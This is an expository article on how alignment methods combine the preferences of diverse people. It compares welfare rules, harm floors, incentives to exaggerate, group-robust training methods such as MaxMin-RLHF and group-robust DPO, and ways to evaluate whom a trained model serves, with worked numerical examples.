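*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system whose designers could switch between these rules by changing one parameter. They asked groups of four or five people in the UK for written opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model drafted 16 statements that the group might accept, and a reward model predicted how much each member would agree with each draft. Depending on the parameter, a welfare function chose the draft with the highest average, product or minimum of predicted agreement. The researchers called the last rule "egalitarian".

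More than 70 per cent of the time, people preferred statements chosen by the average to those from a model that had only been given instructions. On questions that divided a group, every member at least somewhat agreed with the chosen statement in 41 per cent of rounds, compared with 32 per cent when the same model wrote a statement without the selection step.

The choice of welfare function made no such difference. Bakker and colleagues generated statements under all three rules and scored them using people's actual ratings. If the rules worked as intended, the statement chosen to maximize the minimum rating should have had the highest minimum, and likewise for the other two rules. None of the three showed the expected advantage. In the only comparison with a clear difference, the statement chosen to maximize the average had a higher minimum than the one chosen to maximize the minimum.

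Bakker and colleagues suggest that choosing by the average already helps the least satisfied member, which makes sense in a group of four, where one strong objection lowers the average a lot. The reward model may also partly explain the null result. It was trained on pairs of statements rated by the same person, so its training did not fix how one person's level of agreement compares with another's, which affects the minimum but not the ranking by averages. The 16 drafts may also have been too similar for the rules to pick very different ones. The null result is therefore weak evidence that the choice of rule doesn't matter in general, especially because the researchers had removed questions likely to provoke discriminatory attitudes.

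Leaving people out had a clearer effect. When the researchers secretly built statements from only some members' opinions, the excluded members were more likely to disagree with them.

The study also shows how common unreliable ratings are. Participants rated every statement twice, and the researchers dropped anyone whose two sets of ratings differed too much. That removed 33 per cent of the people in the training data and 31 per cent in the evaluation data. If 31 per cent of raters are unreliable, a random group of four has a 77 per cent chance of including at least one. Without this filter, maximin would often have relied on a score that the rater would not have repeated.

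Later work applies the worst-off rule while writing the statement. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) uses search to construct a statement that suits the least satisfied person, and tests the method on opinions collected for the Habermas Machine, a later system for finding common ground. For each person, it measures how unlikely the statement is under a language model given that person's opinion, and the largest of these figures is the statement's score. This avoids having to ask people to rate the statement, but a person may not agree with a statement that is likely given her opinion.

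### Which compromise people prefer

If the theoretical arguments leave the choice of rule open, a developer might ask people which results they find acceptable. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) showed people in the United States three proposals from a health department and asked which was the best compromise. Each proposal benefited three equally large groups by different amounts, for example by cutting the cost of a medical visit. The study mainly compared the sum of the groups' benefits with the Nash product, which multiplies them. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the Nash product ranks options in the same order as the Atkinson formula with ε = 1.

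In the main set of scenarios, every benefit was 1, 51 or 101 units. One proposal might give the three groups 1, 101 and 101 units, while another gives each group 51. The first proposal has a larger sum (203 versus 153) but a smaller product (10,201 versus 132,651).

When the two rules disagreed and participants saw only the numbers, 54 per cent of answers matched the product and 17 per cent the sum. With charts, 67 to 76 per cent matched the product and 11 to 18 per cent the sum. The charts probably did not create this preference, because support for the product was highest among people who saw only a bar chart in which the sum's choice covered the largest area. But the charts do seem to have helped people understand the task. Without them, only 42 per cent of answers picked the right proposal when both rules favoured the same one, not far above the 33 per cent expected from guessing.

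The results are good evidence against the plain sum, but weaker evidence about what should replace it. With benefits of 1, 51 and 101, the sum and the product strictly disagree only when the choice is between (1, 101, 101), in some order, and (51, 51, 51). The product picks the equal proposal, but so do maximin and any Atkinson sum with ε above about 0.47. Someone who chose it may have been multiplying, protecting the worst-off group or just looking for equal numbers. The phrase "best compromise" may also have encouraged people to look for something every group could accept.

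Moore and colleagues report that people also strongly preferred the product to maximin. The two rules can conflict when the benefits vary more freely. For example, (4, 9, 9) has a larger product than (5, 5, 5) but a smaller minimum. Preferring the product in such cases fits Frohlich and Oppenheimer's finding that groups almost never chose to maximise the lowest income. The product also beat the sum minus a penalty for inequality, whatever the size of the penalty, whenever the two rules ranked different proposals first.

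The choice of rule will often make no difference. The sum and the product gave different results in 17 per cent of scenarios with randomly generated benefits, but in only 89 of 12,600 cases from the Moral Machine, a large collection of people's choices about whom a self-driving car should spare.

### Setting a limit on harm

A developer who finds the sum too harsh on Gus and maximin too harsh on everyone else can maximise the sum, provided nobody falls below a set level. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show how to do this for a whole system instead of one output at a time.

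They assume that each person's utility is linear in a fixed list of features. If bluntness is a feature of replies, for instance, each extra unit of bluntness is worth the same amount to Gus, however blunt the reply already is. His preferences are then a list of numbers, θ, one per feature.

The system's behaviour can also be summarised by a list of the same length, which Wojtowicz and colleagues call its impact, ψ. For each choice between two replies, take the difference between their features and multiply it by the probability that the system picks the first reply, minus one half. The average over all the choices the system faces is its impact. A system that picks at random has an impact of zero. A person's welfare is the product of the two lists, which means multiplying them feature by feature and adding up:

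U = θ₁ψ₁ + θ₂ψ₂ + …

Suppose half of an assistant's choices are between a blunt and a gentle reply, and the other half are between an accurate and a less accurate one. In each case the two replies differ by 2 units of the feature. If the assistant picks the blunt reply with probability p and the accurate one with probability q, its impact is (p − ½, q − ½). Ella and Femi each value a unit of bluntness at 4 and a unit of accuracy at 2. Gus values them at −6 and 2, so his welfare is

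−6(p − ½) + 2(q − ½)

Everyone likes accuracy, so q should be 1 under any sensible rule. The disagreement is about p.

| Rule | Chance of a blunt reply | Ella and Femi (each) | Gus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 100% | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| Highest total with nobody below 0 | 67% | 1.67 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Highest total with nobody below 1 | 50% | 1 | 1 | 3 |

No system can give all three people more than 1, so maximin also selects the last row. Maximin is therefore a special case of the method in which the developer sets the minimum as high as possible. The method also improves on plain maximin by picking the system with the highest total when several achieve the same minimum.

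Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that setting a minimum has the same effect as giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. In the example, Gus's weight rises from 1 to 1⅓, where blunt and gentle replies are equally good overall. The extra third is also the amount by which the total falls for each unit added to his minimum. In general, this loss per unit stays the same or increases as the minimum rises.

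Such a rule is closer to the guaranteed minimum that most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups chose than to a prioritarian sum. Welfare here means how much better the system is for someone than random choices would be, not how well her life is going. The rule may therefore give extra weight to a rich person who dislikes the system but none to a poor person who gains a little from it.

The researchers applied their methods to choices people had made about kidney patients, deliveries of donated food, the Moral Machine's dilemmas and replies from language models. The language model data, called Community Alignment, covers 2,387 people. Both maximising total welfare and ordinary RLHF left some of them worse off than random choices would have. Guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of welfare prevented this but lowered average welfare, and higher minimums lowered it more. Most of this loss was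 due to a small number of people whose preferences conflicted with almost everyone else's.

Assuming linear utility did little harm in these tests. Adding squared features improved predictions of choices on both measures of fit only in the kidney domain. If the true utilities were quadratic, using linear ones would have lost at most 4 per cent of total welfare in any of the four domains.

A more serious problem is that this method counts a person's disagreement with the system as a loss of welfare for that person. Someone who decides which patient should get a kidney is judging what should happen to other people. If the system chooses differently, a limit on harm protects the judge from a decision she dislikes, but it doesn't protect the patient. A developer who wants to protect patients has to include their interests in the calculation directly.

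### Why exaggeration pays

All of these calculations use the preferences people report, and people can exaggerate. In the earlier example with outputs A, B and C, maximin picks C if everyone is honest, and Ella gets 6. If she claims that B and C are worth 0 to her, their lowest scores fall to 0, so A wins with a lowest score of 1, and she gets 9. Gus can respond by scoring A at 0. Every output then has a lowest score of 0, and maximin can't choose between them.

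People can also gain by exaggerating under the plain sum. If Gus reports 0, 0 and 10, C wins with 22 points against 18 for A. But in a group of 100, one person can change an average by at most 0.1 points on a scale from 0 to 10, whereas under maximin one false score can still block an output. Deferring to whoever objects most strongly, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest for some cases of sharp disagreement, creates the same incentive to exaggerate.

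People can also manipulate a limit on harm by misreporting their preferences. Suppose the minimum is set at 0 and Gus says a unit of bluntness is worth −12 to him, when its true value to him is −6. Maximising the reported total now favours gentle replies, and the chance of a blunt reply falls from 67 to 25 per cent. Gus's true welfare rises from 0 to 2.5. Ella's and Femi's welfare falls to 0, and only their own minimums keep it from falling further.

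Ordinary RLHF rewards a subtler form of exaggeration. A rater with a mild preference for one reply might choose it 73 per cent of the time. If she acts as if her preference were three times as strong, she chooses it 95 per cent of the time and pulls the system further towards her view. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when choices are noisy in this way, the more a rater overstates her preference, the more she gains. She therefore gains most by picking her favourite every time.

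Some rules completely remove the incentive to exaggerate how much one cares. In one family of rules, people vote on each choice the system faces. The votes record only which reply each person prefers, and a vote for a reply can never make the system less likely to give it. Claiming to care more then has no effect, and voting for the reply one likes less can only hurt the voter. Under another rule, which economists call random dictatorship, the system picks a person at random and gives the reply that person prefers. This is equivalent to giving each reply with a probability equal to its share of the votes.

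Both rules work by ignoring how much people care, which prioritarians and utilitarians both need to know. In the earlier example of voting by self-interest, where each minority member has ten times as much at stake as anyone else, a majority vote leaves the post up, and so does a randomly chosen decider nine times out of ten. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in the worst cases of this kind, a random dictatorship achieves almost none of the possible welfare.

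The losses in their four domains were smaller but still substantial:

| Domain | Total welfare lost by choosing a decider at random | Average gap between majority and minority |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 66 points |
| Language model replies | 26.0% | 60 points |
| Donated food | 31.0% | 52 points |
| Moral Machine | 41.8% | 41 points |

The last column shows the average gap between the shares of people favouring each option. Letting one person chosen at random decide lowers welfare less when most people agree, because that person will probably want what the others want. But welfare varied less between people under this rule than under the utilitarian rule or RLHF when people's choices were consistent. It still left some people in the language model data worse off than random choices would have.

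A developer can still give some priority to the people most at risk without rewarding exaggeration. The proofs allow voting weights to differ between people and between choices, as long as the weights don't depend on what people report. The company could give Ben, the shopkeeper, extra weight on posts that list his address, because the list shows that he is exposed. It could not safely give him extra weight for saying that he is very upset. But some real harms leave no evidence except the victim's own account, and this approach would miss them.

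### Lotteries, before and after the draw

Letting a randomly chosen person decide has egalitarian appeal because everyone has the same chance of being chosen. But once someone is chosen, that person alone decides. Prioritarians disagree about whether the equal chance or the unequal say matters.

In the earlier example of Carlie and Dave, a coin flip will give one of them a well-being of 80 and the other 20, so each expects 50. *Ex ante* prioritarians apply the curve g to each person's expected well-being before the flip. If g is the square root, they score the gamble at 2 × √50, or 14.14, the same as giving both people 50 for certain. *Ex post* prioritarians apply g to each person's well-being after the flip. Whichever way the coin lands, the score is √80 + √20, or 13.42, which is only as good as giving both people 45.

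The two views conflict if the alternative is 46 each for certain. *Ex ante* prioritarians choose the coin flip, as Carlie and Dave would if they cared only about their expected well-being. *Ex post* prioritarians choose 46 each, because that is better than either result of the flip.

*Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* also describes a third method. For each possible outcome, it finds the level that would be just as good if everyone had it, then averages those levels. The table applies all three methods with square roots and shows, for each method, the level that would be just as good as the prospect if everyone were certain to have it.

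| Prospect | *Ex ante* | *Ex post* | Average of equal levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlie is at 80 and Dave at 20, for certain | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| A coin decides who is at 80 and who is at 20 | 50 | 45 | 45 |
| A coin puts both at 80 or both at 20 | 50 | 45 | 50 |
| Both are at 50, for certain | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The first two rows apply to choosing a decider at random. On the *ex post* view, flipping a coin is no better than giving Carlie the higher level, so if the results are equally unequal, letting a random person decide is no better than always letting the same person decide. Someone who thinks the lottery is fairer needs to accept either the *ex ante* view or a separate egalitarian belief that people have a right to an equal chance.

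The third method gives a different figure from the *ex post* view whenever some possible outcomes are better than others, as in the third row. If Carlie and Dave are certain to end up equally well off, it treats them as a single person who cares only about expected well-being. Its drawback is that the choice between two risky policies can depend on the well-being of people neither policy affects.

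How often the developer draws lots also matters. Suppose Ella and Gus disagree about 100 requests, and each request is worth 1 unit to whoever gets their way. If the developer draws once and lets the winner decide every request, one person gets 100 units and the other gets none. If the developer draws again for each request, each person will almost certainly get between 35 and 65. Wojtowicz and colleagues treat these procedures as equivalent because each person's expected welfare is the same. They also show that a single model can match that expected welfare, or come as close as the developer likes, by varying its answers at random. *Ex ante* prioritarians would agree that the two procedures are equally good, but *ex post* prioritarians would much prefer the repeated draws.

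Repeated draws even things out only when no single request matters much more than the rest. If one of the 100 decisions is whether to leave up a post containing Ben's address, winning half of the others will not make up for losing that one.

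## Training a model and checking whom it serves

Once a developer has chosen a rule for combining people's scores, she has to build it into training. Ordinary RLHF trains a model to produce outputs that score well on one reward model. To favour the worse off, she can instead train the model to produce outputs that score well for whichever group is faring worst at that point in training.

### A reward model for each group

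Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that one reward model can't fully serve groups that want different things. They compare how well a group would do with a model trained only for it and how well it does with the pooled model. Under their assumptions, the group's loss is at least proportional to

d × (1 − s)

where s is the group's share of the data and d measures how unusual its preferences are. If the share falls from 50 to 10 per cent, this minimum loss rises by 80 per cent.

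Their alternative applies maximin to groups, which they call an egalitarian rule. It has five steps:

1. The developer decides how many groups to look for and gives each one a provisional reward model.
2. The program puts each rater in the group whose reward model gives the highest probability to all the choices she made.
3. It refits each reward model to its members' comparisons, then repeats steps 2 and 3 until the groups settle.
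4. It works out which group gets the lowest average reward from the language model.
5. It adjusts the language model to raise that group's reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and returns to step 4.

Suppose a rater has made three comparisons. The first group's reward model assigns her choices probabilities of 90, 80 and 60 per cent, and the second group's assigns them 30, 50 and 70 per cent. Multiplying these gives 0.43 for the first group and 0.11 for the second, so she joins the first. She doesn't have to disclose her religion or income, but groups formed this way may not match the groups that a post attacks.

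In a small test with the language model GPT-2, 80 per cent of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20 per cent wanted short ones. Training with a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy case because one review can satisfy both groups.

The larger test used Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 simulated the raters. Chakraborty and colleagues first measured how accurately a single reward model predicted each group's choices as one group increasingly outnumbered the other.

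| Size of the two groups | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Even at a 2:1 majority, the reward model predicted the minority's choices no better than chance. The researchers then trained language models for three pairs of groups. GPT-4 judged how often each trained model beat the original on 50 test prompts, by a group's standards. In the last column, group B is the minority.

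| Groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Pooled, 1:1 | Pooled, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, group A | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| Pair 1, group B | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Pair 2, group A | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| Pair 2, group B | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Pair 3, group A | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| Pair 3, group B | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF beats the last column by 10 to 15 points for group B. But it seems to have learned from evenly divided raters, so the fairer comparison is with the 1:1 column, where it leads by only 1 to 8 points. With 50 prompts, the standard error of each figure is about 7 points. All six differences favor MaxMin-RLHF, but most could easily be due to chance. The study gives stronger evidence that unbalanced pooling hurts a minority than that maximin improves on balanced pooling.

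The method also needs enough data from each group. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that MaxMin-RLHF's replies scored worse with the minority as its share of the data shrank. The paper proposes learning traits that the groups share, so that a small group's reward model can also draw on other people's comparisons.

Another problem with Step 4 is that it compares reward levels between groups. As with Ana's and Ben's scores, adding a constant to one group's rewards can change which group counts as worst off. The developer could set the average score of the original model's replies to zero for every group. The "worst-off" group would then be the one that has gained least from training, and the original model may already have served that group best.

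### Group weights without reward models

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It treats a reply's score as β times the logarithm of this ratio:

probability under the trained model / probability under the original model

Here β is a constant that the developer sets. If x is the preferred reply's score minus the rejected reply's score, the loss for that comparison is

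ln(1 + e^(−x))

Before training, both ratios are 1, so x is 0 and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the reply the rater preferred.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, train the model to minimise the average loss of the group with the highest loss. The developer must know the groups in advance, and adds each group's name to its prompts. During training, the program multiplies each group's weight by e^(step size × loss), rescales the weights so that they add up to 1, and uses them to update the model. It also corrects for group size. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.4 and 0.8. With a step size of 1, their weights become 40 and 60 per cent. If the losses stay the same, the weights become 31 and 69 per cent in the next round.

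GRPO also stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization, a different method in which a "group" is a set of replies to the same prompt. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that this method has a structural weakness when users' preferences differ.

Ramesh and colleagues first tested their group-robust method on simulated groups, with 300 comparisons in each of 20 runs. When the groups differed only in size, giving the smaller group's answers proportionally more weight worked nearly as well as the group-robust method. When the groups were the same size but had different preferences, this reweighting did nothing, while the group-robust method still reduced the highest loss.

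They then trained Gemma-2B, a small language model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 questions per country. Over five runs, the group-robust version had a lower loss and higher accuracy for the worst-served country than the ordinary version, and a smaller gap between countries. Groups 2 and 5 had the worst results, and had already done badly before this stage of training. If the numbering follows the order in which the paper lists the countries, these were Egypt and Japan, which had 570 and 712 questions, so a shortage of data would not explain their results.

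The training data treated each country's most popular answer as the preferred one and a random other answer as the rejected one. This method kept larger countries from outvoting smaller ones, but a Nigerian who disagreed with most other Nigerians, for example, had no influence.

The method also depends on how well its sample represents each group. *TPO* (2026) points out that group-robust training treats each group's data as fixed. If the Egyptians who use the finished system ask different questions or have different preferences from the Egyptians surveyed, the system may serve them poorly even if its training loss was low. *TPO* proposes making training robust to such changes within groups too.

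### Repeated decisions and running totals

When a system makes many decisions that affect the same people, the fair choice can depend on who has benefited so far. Suppose an assistant gives one unit at a time to Ella or Gus. The developer scores their final totals with a rank-weighted sum, which gives the lower total a weight of 2 and the higher total a weight of 1. If Ella has 10 units and Gus has 2, giving Gus the next unit scores 2 × 3 + 10 = 16, while giving it to Ella scores 2 × 2 + 11 = 15. If Gus has 10 and Ella has 2, Ella should get the next unit instead.

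Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar example to show why ordinary reinforcement learning, which adds up the rewards from each step, can't pursue this goal directly. If the developer applies the rank-weighted sum to each step separately, every step scores 1, because one person gets a unit and the other gets nothing. Ten steps then add up to 10 whether Ella gets every unit or the two take turns. If the developer applies the sum to the final totals instead, (10, 0) scores 10 and (5, 5) scores 15.

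To repair this, Siddique and colleagues add each person's running total to the state, which is the information the system uses to choose its next action. The reward for a step is then the change in the score of the totals:

reward = φ(totals after the step) − φ(totals before the step)

where φ is the rank-weighted sum. If the units go to Ella, Gus and Ella, the totals are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1), which score 1, 3 and 4. The rewards are 1, 2 and 1, and the second is larger because that unit goes to the person who is behind. They add up to the final score of 4, since every score in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Standard training methods therefore work again.

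Siddique and colleagues say they want to maximise the score of people's average totals, but the running-total method maximises the average score of the final totals. If a coin flip decides which of two people gets all ten units, the average totals are (5, 5), which score 15, but either result of the flip scores only 10. *Ex ante* and *ex post* prioritarians have a similar disagreement about Carlie and Dave.

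The method can change how a system behaves without retraining it. A small additional network learns to predict how much each possible action will add to the final score, given the current state and totals. When the system is in use, the program multiplies the original probability of each action by e^(λ × predicted score), then rescales the probabilities. The developer chooses λ, which sets the strength of the correction. For example, if the system would choose action A 80 per cent of the time and action B 20 per cent, with predicted scores of −1 and 1, setting λ to 1 raises the chance of B to 65 per cent.

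In one simulation, an agent gathered four crops that represented four people. The table gives the results for one of the three training algorithms.

| Method | Total reward | Best crop | Worst crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for the total | 700 | 700 | 0.01 |
| The same agent, adjusted in use | 804 | 724 | 0.03 |
| Trained for the rank-weighted sum | 483 | 203 | 52 |

Adjusting the agent during use raised the total reward and lowered a standard measure of inequality from 1.00 to 0.88. But the worst crop still produced almost nothing, because nearly all the improvement went to the other three. A developer who looked only at those two measures would have missed this. Training directly for the rank-weighted sum helped the worst crop with one algorithm, but reduced the total reward by 31 per cent. With the other two algorithms, it left the worst crop near zero. The adjustment worked better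 in a simulation of sea otters and abalone, where it produced the highest population for the less numerous species.

### Several models instead of one

If people can get different responses, a developer can avoid some conflicts by training several models. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, train a separate policy, or way of choosing actions, for each cluster of people with similar values. They judge a set of clusters by how well it matches individuals' preferences and by how much the two most similar clusters disagree, because one policy could serve both if they hardly disagree.

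Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, use a similar approach for devices such as exoskeletons, motorised frames that help people walk. A separate policy for every user would have too little data to learn from, and the maker of a medical device would have to validate each one. Preference-based Reward Clustering (PREC) instead lets the developer set the number of policies. It sorts users into groups much as MaxMin-RLHF does, but also counts each user at 5 per cent of the normal weight in the groups she doesn't belong to. This keeps a small group's reward model from depending entirely on a few people's mistakes.

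Kim and colleagues scored the policies on three measures: the average score across all users, the average among the worst-off 30 per cent (which they call egalitarian welfare), and the geometric mean of everyone's scores (a version of the Nash product). They tested four simulated robots with 30 simulated users, each of whom labelled 50 or 100 short clips of movement as good or bad. With three or five policies, PREC beat both a single pooled policy and individual policies on every measure for all four robots. These advantages largely remained when the researchers altered 16 or 28 per cent of the labels to imitate human error.

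A failure can be much clearer in the score of the worst-off 30 per cent than in the average. For one robot, removing two components of PREC lowered the average score from 0.58 to 0.48, but the score of the worst-off 30 per cent fell from 0.48 to 0.19. For another robot in the same comparison, the paper gives a geometric mean of 0.421 and an ordinary average of 0.413. A geometric mean can't exceed the average of the same scores, so at least one of these two figures must be wrong if both cover the same users.

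PREC gives no priority to the worse off in training. It helps them by giving them a separate policy from people who want something different. Separate policies won't work for the post listing Ben's address, because the company must either leave it up or take it down for everyone.

### Testing against a pooled model

A rule can affect the finished system less than you would expect from its formula. In the labelling-budget experiments by Ding and colleagues, for instance, changing the priorities hardly changed whom the trained models served. A developer therefore has to measure how people fare under the finished system.

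People whose ratings were not used in training should test the system. Testing it with the same raters on new questions would show only that it serves those raters well. Chakraborty and colleagues kept 10 of the 40 simulated users in each group for testing, but GPT-4 both simulated the raters and judged the results. A developer should recruit new people from each group to judge the results themselves. She should also repeat the test after release, because a group's questions and preferences can change.

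She should compare the system with a pooled model trained on the same labels. If the pooled model learns from ten times as many people in one group as in the other, while the new method learns from equal numbers, she can't tell whether the method or the balance of the groups made the difference. A second baseline that gives each group equal weight is also useful, since balancing the groups produced much of the improvement in some of the experiments above.

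Pooling isn't a neutral baseline either. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, ordinary RLHF has the same average effect on each person as picking a random rater for each request and following that rater's choice. People who supply more of the labels are more likely to be picked, so the developer should report who the pooled model's raters were.

For each system, she should report every group's average with a margin of error, along with the average among the worst-served tenth of individuals. She should identify that tenth using half of each person's answers and calculate its average using the other half, as with the worst-off group.

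### Levelling down in a trained model

These invented figures show how satisfied users are, from 0 to 100, with a pooled model and three alternatives.

| Model | Majority | Minority | Gap | Lowest tenth of all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 80 | 55 | 25 | 35 |
| A | 78 | 64 | 14 | 44 |
| B | 66 | 55 | 11 | 35 |
| C | 84 | 57 | 27 | 36 |

Model B has the smallest gap, but only because the majority is 14 points worse off than under the pooled model. No group in the table gains. Parfit's levelling-down objection concerns this kind of change. A developer who aimed only to reduce the gap would choose B, though a prioritarian would see no advantage in it.

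If 200 people from each group test each model, and individual scores typically differ from the group's average by about 20 points, the margin of error for a difference between two models is about 4 points. The minority's 9-point gain under A is therefore clearly real, but its 2-point gain under C could be due to chance. For B, the test can rule out a large gain for the minority but not a small one.

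If we take the averages at face value, C makes both groups better off than the pooled model does, even though it widens the gap between them. The choice between A and C depends on the rule. A is better under maximin applied to the groups, and also if we add up the two group averages. If the majority makes up 90 per cent of users and everyone is at their group's average, choosing A over C means that nine people lose 6 points for every person who gains 7. The plain sum over people is then higher under C, and a prioritarian sum is higher under A only when ε is above about 6.9.

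Training for the worst-off group can cause levelling down. If members of one group split evenly on every comparison, no model can get that group's average DPO loss below 0.69, however much weight the group receives. A second group whose members agree 95 per cent of the time could have a loss of only 0.20. Group-robust training keeps moving weight to the divided group, and the second group's loss could rise to 0.69 without increasing the worst group's loss. That would make the second group worse off without helping the first.

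Ramesh and colleagues offer a partial remedy, which is to minimise a mixture of the average loss and the highest loss:

(1 − χ) × average loss + χ × highest loss

With two groups and χ at 0.5, the group with the higher loss gets three quarters of the weight and the other always gets a quarter. This penalizes neglect of the better-served group, though most of the weight still goes to a group that more weight can't help. The researchers leave open how to choose χ. In their survey experiment, the worst-served country's results improved as the gap between countries narrowed, so the gap didn't narrow purely through levelling down.

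Wojtowicz and colleagues warn that choosing weights and minimum levels concentrates power in whoever sets them, and that developers already make such choices in ordinary RLHF when they select raters. Outsiders could judge how a developer uses this power only if the developer published who supplied the labels, how much each group's answers counted, and how much better or worse each group fared than under the pooled model.
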